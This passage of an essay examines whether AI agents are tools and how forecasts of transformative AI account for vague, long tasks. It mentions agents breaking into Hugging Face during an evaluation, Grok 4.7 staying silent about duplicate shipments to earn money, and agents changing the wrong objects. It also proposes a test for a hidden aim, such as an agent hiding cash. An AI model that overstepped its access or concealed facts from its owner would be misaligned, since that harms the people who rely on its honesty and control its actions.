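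The argument fails at its third premise. An agent that misunderstands "customer" has chosen a meaning itself instead of leaving the choice to the manager, and the error in its report comes from that choice. A spreadsheet, by contrast, does nothing until someone types a formula. The agents in UnderSpecBench acted in most runs, and often changed the wrong object when the target was vague. If they had left the choice to people, they would have stopped to ask and done much less damage.

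A system with bad judgement can still act on its own, just as a trader who loses money on every deal is still making the deals. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts the incident among the triggers of that September's alarm about AI.

Someone might rescue the third premise by weakening it to the claim that agents need people to choose their aims for good results. That is true of a lot of current work. But then the fourth premise has to change too, and it becomes false, because a junior lawyer also needs a partner to set the aim and catch mistakes, and nobody calls the lawyer a tool. The weaker argument shows that agents need supervision, but not that they will get it or that the supervisor will be able to stop them.

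Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control is better than this one because it relies on permissions, monitoring and law rather than on AI systems being incompetent. Those limits could constrain even a very capable system, though a careless company could fail to apply them to a less capable one.

### From a long run to aims of its own

Working alone for days is good evidence that a system is an agent in the ordinary sense, but it does not prove that the system wants anything. Agency in a stronger sense would require aims that nobody gave the system, that it kept when its circumstances changed, and that it would give something up to pursue.

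The length of a run is weak evidence of whether a system is a tool or an agent, since even a thermostat can run for twenty years. With a language model, much of the length comes from the scaffold's loop. In the 19-day run, people had set the goal, and a larger budget might have kept the same system going for another week without any change to the model.

Clark (2026) suggests a higher bar for independence in *Import AI 458*. He thinks continued progress makes it more likely that "this tool itself becomes independent", and that a system might soon be smart enough to develop its own successor. Building a successor would take extraordinary ability, but a company could order a system to do it, as companies now order agents to write training code. Whether the system was still a tool would depend more on who started the project and who could cancel it than on how difficult it was.

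Whether a system is a tool is better judged by the choices it makes during a run than by the run's length. Fable 5.2 showed initiative in deciding what Mollick's business should sell, but it was still pursuing the income he had asked for. Grok 4.7 went further by adopting a policy of keeping quiet about duplicate shipments. Nobody had asked it to be dishonest, but its silence also helped it make money, which was the goal it had been given.

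Both agents chose their own means, and Grok chose bad ones. Choosing bad means is enough to cause harm, and calling such a system a tool could lead its owner to watch it less closely than they should. Sinha objects instead to language that presents AI as an autonomous mind and, like Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks it misdirects public concern.

An experiment could come closer to testing for the stronger sense of agency by withdrawing the agent's goal. Halfway through the simulated year, the owner of the vending business could announce that profit no longer matters and tell the agent to give the remaining stock to charity. If the agent complied, it was following an instruction, but if it hid cash or kept bargaining for better margins, it might have an aim that nobody else now shares. The new instruction would have to stay in the context window throughout, since an agent that forgot its instructions,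 as Yue's did, would behave in much the same way.

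## What the limits mean for forecasts of transformative AI

Forecasters of transformative AI have to decide how much the difficulty of long, vague tasks will delay it. They have accounted for this difficulty in several ways, and the choice of method can move the predicted date by years or decades.

### How long a learner waits for a verdict

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when someone could afford it. She started from the human brain, which she assumed performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A model of roughly that power needs a certain number of training examples, so the computation required to train it depends on how long each example lasts.

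Cotra explains in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021) that a model predicting the next word gets feedback immediately. A model playing StarCraft may get feedback after ten minutes, and one attempting a college maths problem may work for an hour before it can check the answer. For evolution, one training example is an animal's whole life, and the feedback is whether it reproduced.

Cotra called this wait the effective horizon length. Roughly:

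training compute = calculations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

METR's time horizon differs from the effective horizon because it measures how long a task takes a person. A week-long programming job with tests that run every minute has a long time horizon but can have a short effective horizon. Trainers can also shorten the wait for feedback with intermediate rewards, for instance by rewarding a coffee-making robot for reaching the kitchen.

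Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the figures Cotra used for three ranges:

| Wait for feedback | Calculations needed, with 2020 methods | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 17 minutes | About 10³² | 15% |
| 17 minutes to 12 days | About 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| 12 days to 32 years | About 10³⁷ | 20% |

Cotra gave the remaining weight to other comparisons with biology and to the possibility that all the comparisons were too low. Each row requires about 300 times as much computation as the one above. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years, and spending to double every two years after 2025. At these rates, affordable computation grows about 2.5-fold a year, so moving down one row delays transformative AI by a little over six years. Her median forecast was about 2050, and she considered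 the effective horizon the largest uncertainty.

By 2022, Cotra thought short-horizon training might go further than she had assumed. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, up from about 8% in the original calculation.

Cotra's growth estimate was the bigger problem. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that she underestimated the annual growth in effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms. A passage from it, quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, puts algorithmic progress at 200% a year, against the 30% she assumed. At 200%, moving down a row adds about three years instead of six. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that she also seriously misjudged how much computation was needed, which was the hard part to estimate.

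### From a working week to a working year

By METR's measure, the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times as long, so this time horizon would have to double about 5.6 times to reach it. That would take about 20 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 40 months at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

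METR's software tasks are tidier than most jobs, so suppose that agents' time horizons are ten times shorter on vague tasks. The table shows how long it would take for those shorter horizons to reach a working year under different assumptions about future progress.

| Vague tasks compared with clear ones | Clear tasks double every 3.6 months | Clear tasks double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 20 months | 40 months |
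| Ten times shorter, same growth rate | 32 months | 63 months |
| Ten times shorter, doubling half as often | 65 months | 126 months |
| Success levels off below 50% | Never | Never |

A constant tenfold lag adds only 12 months to the forecast at the faster growth rate. Even the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps that Naam calculated from company data, taken at face value, would add about a year and a half. A slower growth rate delays the forecast far more, and a ceiling makes the extrapolation useless.

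The best scores on freelance projects and on Epoch AI's own work are still rising, which is evidence against a ceiling at today's level. It is not yet clear whether AI systems' performance on underspecified tasks trails their performance on well-specified ones by a constant lag or is improving more slowly. METR found that models improved at similar rates on messier and cleaner software tasks, which favours a constant lag. But all of those tasks could be scored automatically, and nobody has measured a time horizon for work that only a person can judge.

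Measuring time horizons on vague tasks would not quickly show whether the gap with clear tasks is widening. At the faster rate, horizons on clear tasks grow tenfold in a year. If horizons on vague tasks doubled half as often, a tenfold gap would widen to about 32-fold over that year. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covered more than a tenfold range, and that much uncertainty could obscure the roughly threefold increase in the gap.

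Published extrapolations depend just as heavily on the growth rate. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt calculated that if time horizons doubled every 170 days, AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in four years, at which point automation might start to speed up AI research substantially. With the current doubling time of about 110 days, the same growth would take a little over two and a half years, until early 2028. *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that at least one of these must be true: the benchmarks can reach their limit without AGI, the fast pace will soon slow, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. Even if growth slowed after two years at the fast pace, models would have horizons about ten times as long as the older trend would have produced.

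Moving from week-long to year-long tasks may also be easier than the difference in length suggests. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra points out that teams routinely split up a year-long project, which nobody can usefully do with an hour of debugging. If long projects are collections of shorter ones, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing others. One of her colleagues at METR therefore suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would take to complete it.

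Cotra doubts that dividing long projects into small, well-specified tasks will fully work. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs the wider picture might itself take two months, and that planning is also the vaguest part of the project. If an agent misunderstands which report a customer needs and splits the work into fifty well-specified pieces, it will still produce the wrong report, though sooner.

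### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Its authors thought this was the most likely course, but their median forecasts were later, and they moved later still during 2025. By January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timeline.

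The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" earlier again, to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

The group's first model used METR's time horizons to date this milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes two large weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagree about how much the growth in horizons will speed up. The second problem alone could move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

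In August the group therefore gave most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

This gives spring 2028. A doubling time of three and a half months would move this to late 2027. The evidence for the doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That growth rate may still be roughly right if employees overestimate by the same proportion every time, but it will look too fast if a popular new model makes them more enthusiastic.

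METR's report on Anthropic overturned the forecasts again less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from the report that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

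| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

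The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of these methods draw on data from Anthropic or on METR's single estimate about the company. The February date is the least reliable because the forecasters kept only the few simulations from their model that matched the surprise. If the model lacks something important, those simulations may match the present for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later.

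Their model represents judgement as research taste, a skill separate from coding. In August, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast research taste improves after seeing early results from P-Zero Research, whose test found Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on verifiable tasks. The forecast therefore takes a rate of improvement from scored problems and applies it to research, where choosing the problem is part of the work.

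### A model without time horizons

METR's simpler model, which Thomas Kwa wrote in about 15 hours in February, has eight parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. It ignores time horizons and estimates *a*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

*a* = 1 / (1 + (*E*/*K*)^*v*)

*K* is the effective compute of the best AI, and *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The exponent *v* determines how quickly the share of tasks AI can do rises with effective compute. If *v* is one third, a 20-fold increase in effective compute raises that share from 50% to 73%, and the next 20-fold increase raises it to 88%. Going from 50% to 99% takes about a millionfold increase.

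Kwa assumed that in early 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and the supply of computation 2.6-fold, or 13-fold together. If that pace held, the millionfold increase would take a little over five years. AI would take under three years to get from half the tasks to 99% with the most favourable value of *v* in Kwa's range, and seven and a half years with the least favourable.

If agents keep getting better at well-specified tasks but struggle to take over messy ones, *v* is low. According to Kwa, the model's two key uncertainties are how effective compute relates to the automation of real tasks and how to measure algorithmic progress. The simulations also include automation speeding up research, and their median date for 99% automation is late 2032.

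Some of the model's assumptions are deliberately cautious. In the model, AI never automates every task, and it cannot make up for a missing human skill by doing more of something else. The model also leaves out any separate gain from superhuman research taste. Kwa still expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone slows it. However, the parameter values are educated guesses, and Kwa doubts the model can be tested against past data because AI automated hardly any research before 2025.

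### The share of work that stays slow

The limit on researchers who only code faster applies to any job. If AI leaves a share *f* of the work at the old speed and makes the rest *s* times as fast, then:

speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

If a fifth of the work takes as long as before and the rest becomes ten times as fast, the whole job becomes about 3.6 times as fast. However fast the rest becomes, the whole job can't become more than five times as fast.

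| Share not accelerated (*f*) | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Kwa's model uses the limit, with *f* equal to 1 − *a*. An uplift of 20 requires *f* to fall to 5% or less, so the August extrapolation, which extends the uplift curve that far, assumes that AI will take over nearly all of a programmer's deciding and checking as well as the typing.

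There are good reasons to expect *f* to fall. In the example with *f* at 20%, the slow fifth of the job takes up about 70% of the time the job still requires, so a company has a strong incentive to automate it next. A laboratory can also rearrange the work to need less judgement. For example, if experiments are cheap, it can run twenty plausible ones instead of asking a senior researcher to pick the best two.

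But *f* can grow too. When code is easier to produce, reviewers have more to read, and someone has to interpret the results of twenty experiments instead of one. A reviewer who properly reads changes as long as those in GitHub's rewrite will not finish ten times as fast. Computing power may also run short, so a laboratory can't always run more experiments instead of choosing them well.

The two models treat the final few per cent of automation differently. Kwa's curve approaches full automation without reaching it. The AI Futures Model lets its curve for coding automation pass 100% (the default ceiling is 105%), on the grounds that it is unrealistic to expect people to stay better at some important coding tasks forever. Little data supports either choice, and both curves can fit the same measurements until AI systems get close to full automation.

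### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have mostly underestimated recent AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. The table includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
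|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July, on Todd's count |
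| Work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but his forecasts had often fallen between the fast trend since 2024 and the older, slower one.

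Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check most answers, while forecasts about the wider economy held up. We would expect this pattern if verifiable work improves first and *f* stays large in ordinary jobs, but slow adoption by companies would also produce it. Revenue fits the pattern less well, because customers paid more for AI than most forecasters had expected. However, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

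*AI 2027* has been one of the more accurate forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and the *AI 2027* team raised this to 70–90% in August. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that the estimated uplift for researchers was only 17% of the scenario's prediction. The team replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken their prediction. By November they thought the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario, which answers the objection about uplift if METR's estimate is right.

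Forecasters close to the research were also surprised. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Greenblatt had already raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He also predicted there that by the end of 2026, agents would have horizons of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check. The conversion of Bun, which might have taken three engineers a year, fits the low end of that range, although an engineer supervised it.

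Cotra's record shows that a forecaster who has just underestimated progress can easily overshoot when correcting the error. After METR's result for Opus 4.6, she replaced her year-end forecast of 24 hours with a guess of more than 100. The figure reported in November was about a working week, well above her first forecast and well below her second. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since then.

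She also put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at about 10%, because models still lacked research judgement and creativity. She thought it much more likely within three or five years, and she could no longer find a solid trend showing that it would not happen soon.

### Measuring ability without a proper scale

Every extrapolation here draws a line through measurements of ability, but *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody has a scale on which such a line means much. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but one point on a benchmark may not be the same increase in ability everywhere on its scale. A student who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but it would be absurd to say the first student is 50% better.

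The same problem is more pronounced with time horizons. If ability rose in proportion to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which had more than twice the horizon, would be bigger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. If ability instead rises with the logarithm of the horizon, the step is a little over one doubling among many. Lewis notes that the steep curve of time horizons and the fairly straight line of the Epoch Capabilities Index show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes.

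The index has the same problem. It combines benchmarks by assuming that scores on every test rise with ability along an S-shaped curve of the same form, and the measured gap between two models depends on that assumption. Researchers also design benchmarks to tell current models apart. If newer tests spread models out differently from older ones, the index could show an acceleration that comes partly from the tests. Lewis thinks this might explain why the index and the time horizons both started rising faster in 2024.

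This weakens the November forecasts more than it weakens the simple 20-month extrapolation. "Twice as fast" compares two slopes, so it is meaningful only if equal steps along the axis represent equal gains in ability. The public evidence for METR's estimate also rests on Anthropic's version of the same index. The extrapolation requires only that the trend in hours continue until it reaches a threshold, so it can be right even if hours are a poor measure of ability.

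Reaching the threshold might still change little. Cotra described this difficulty to Filan in 2021, saying that people who extrapolated from AI's achievements disagreed about what to count. Some counted the jobs AI had automated, found perhaps 0.1%, and concluded that transformative AI was a thousand years away. Others counted vision, speech and language as achieved and concluded that it was almost here. Partly to avoid that argument, she had based her own forecast on the brain, but she then had to choose an effective horizon between one second and 32 years.

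### What would change each forecast

Lifland and colleagues give AI a 35% to 65% chance of surpassing top experts at nearly all white-collar work before 2028. Their fastest method predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027, and most of their other methods predict one by the end of that year. Critics will therefore be able to test the forecast early. If another investigation like METR's found in mid-2027 that AI was still speeding up progress by only about 1.7 times, that would suggest the forecast was too fast.

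On Kwa's assumptions, near-complete automation of AI research is more likely in the early 2030s. Repeated measurements of how much research AI can take over as models improve would be the most informative evidence, because they would help determine *v*. If a model gained ten points on the capabilities index without taking over any more of the researchers' work, the forecast date would move later. Cotra is watching for research judgement, so a model that chose good problems without help would remove her main reason for doubting that automation is close.

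Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adapt, so another mathematical proof should not change their view much. They would have more reason to reconsider if ordinary companies handed whole open-ended jobs to AI within a few years and productivity rose sharply as a result. Lewis's doubts would shrink if an index predicted, over several generations of models, how much paid work people handed to AI.

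Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work could provide some of this evidence with fairly little effort, if Epoch keeps the same 11 tasks and counts how many each new model completes to the employee standard. If the count rose from November's zero to five or six within a year, the slow share of the work would be shrinking, at least at Epoch. If average scores rose past 95% but Epoch's staff still had to correct every piece, *f* would be steady, and faster models would save Epoch much less time than their scores suggest.
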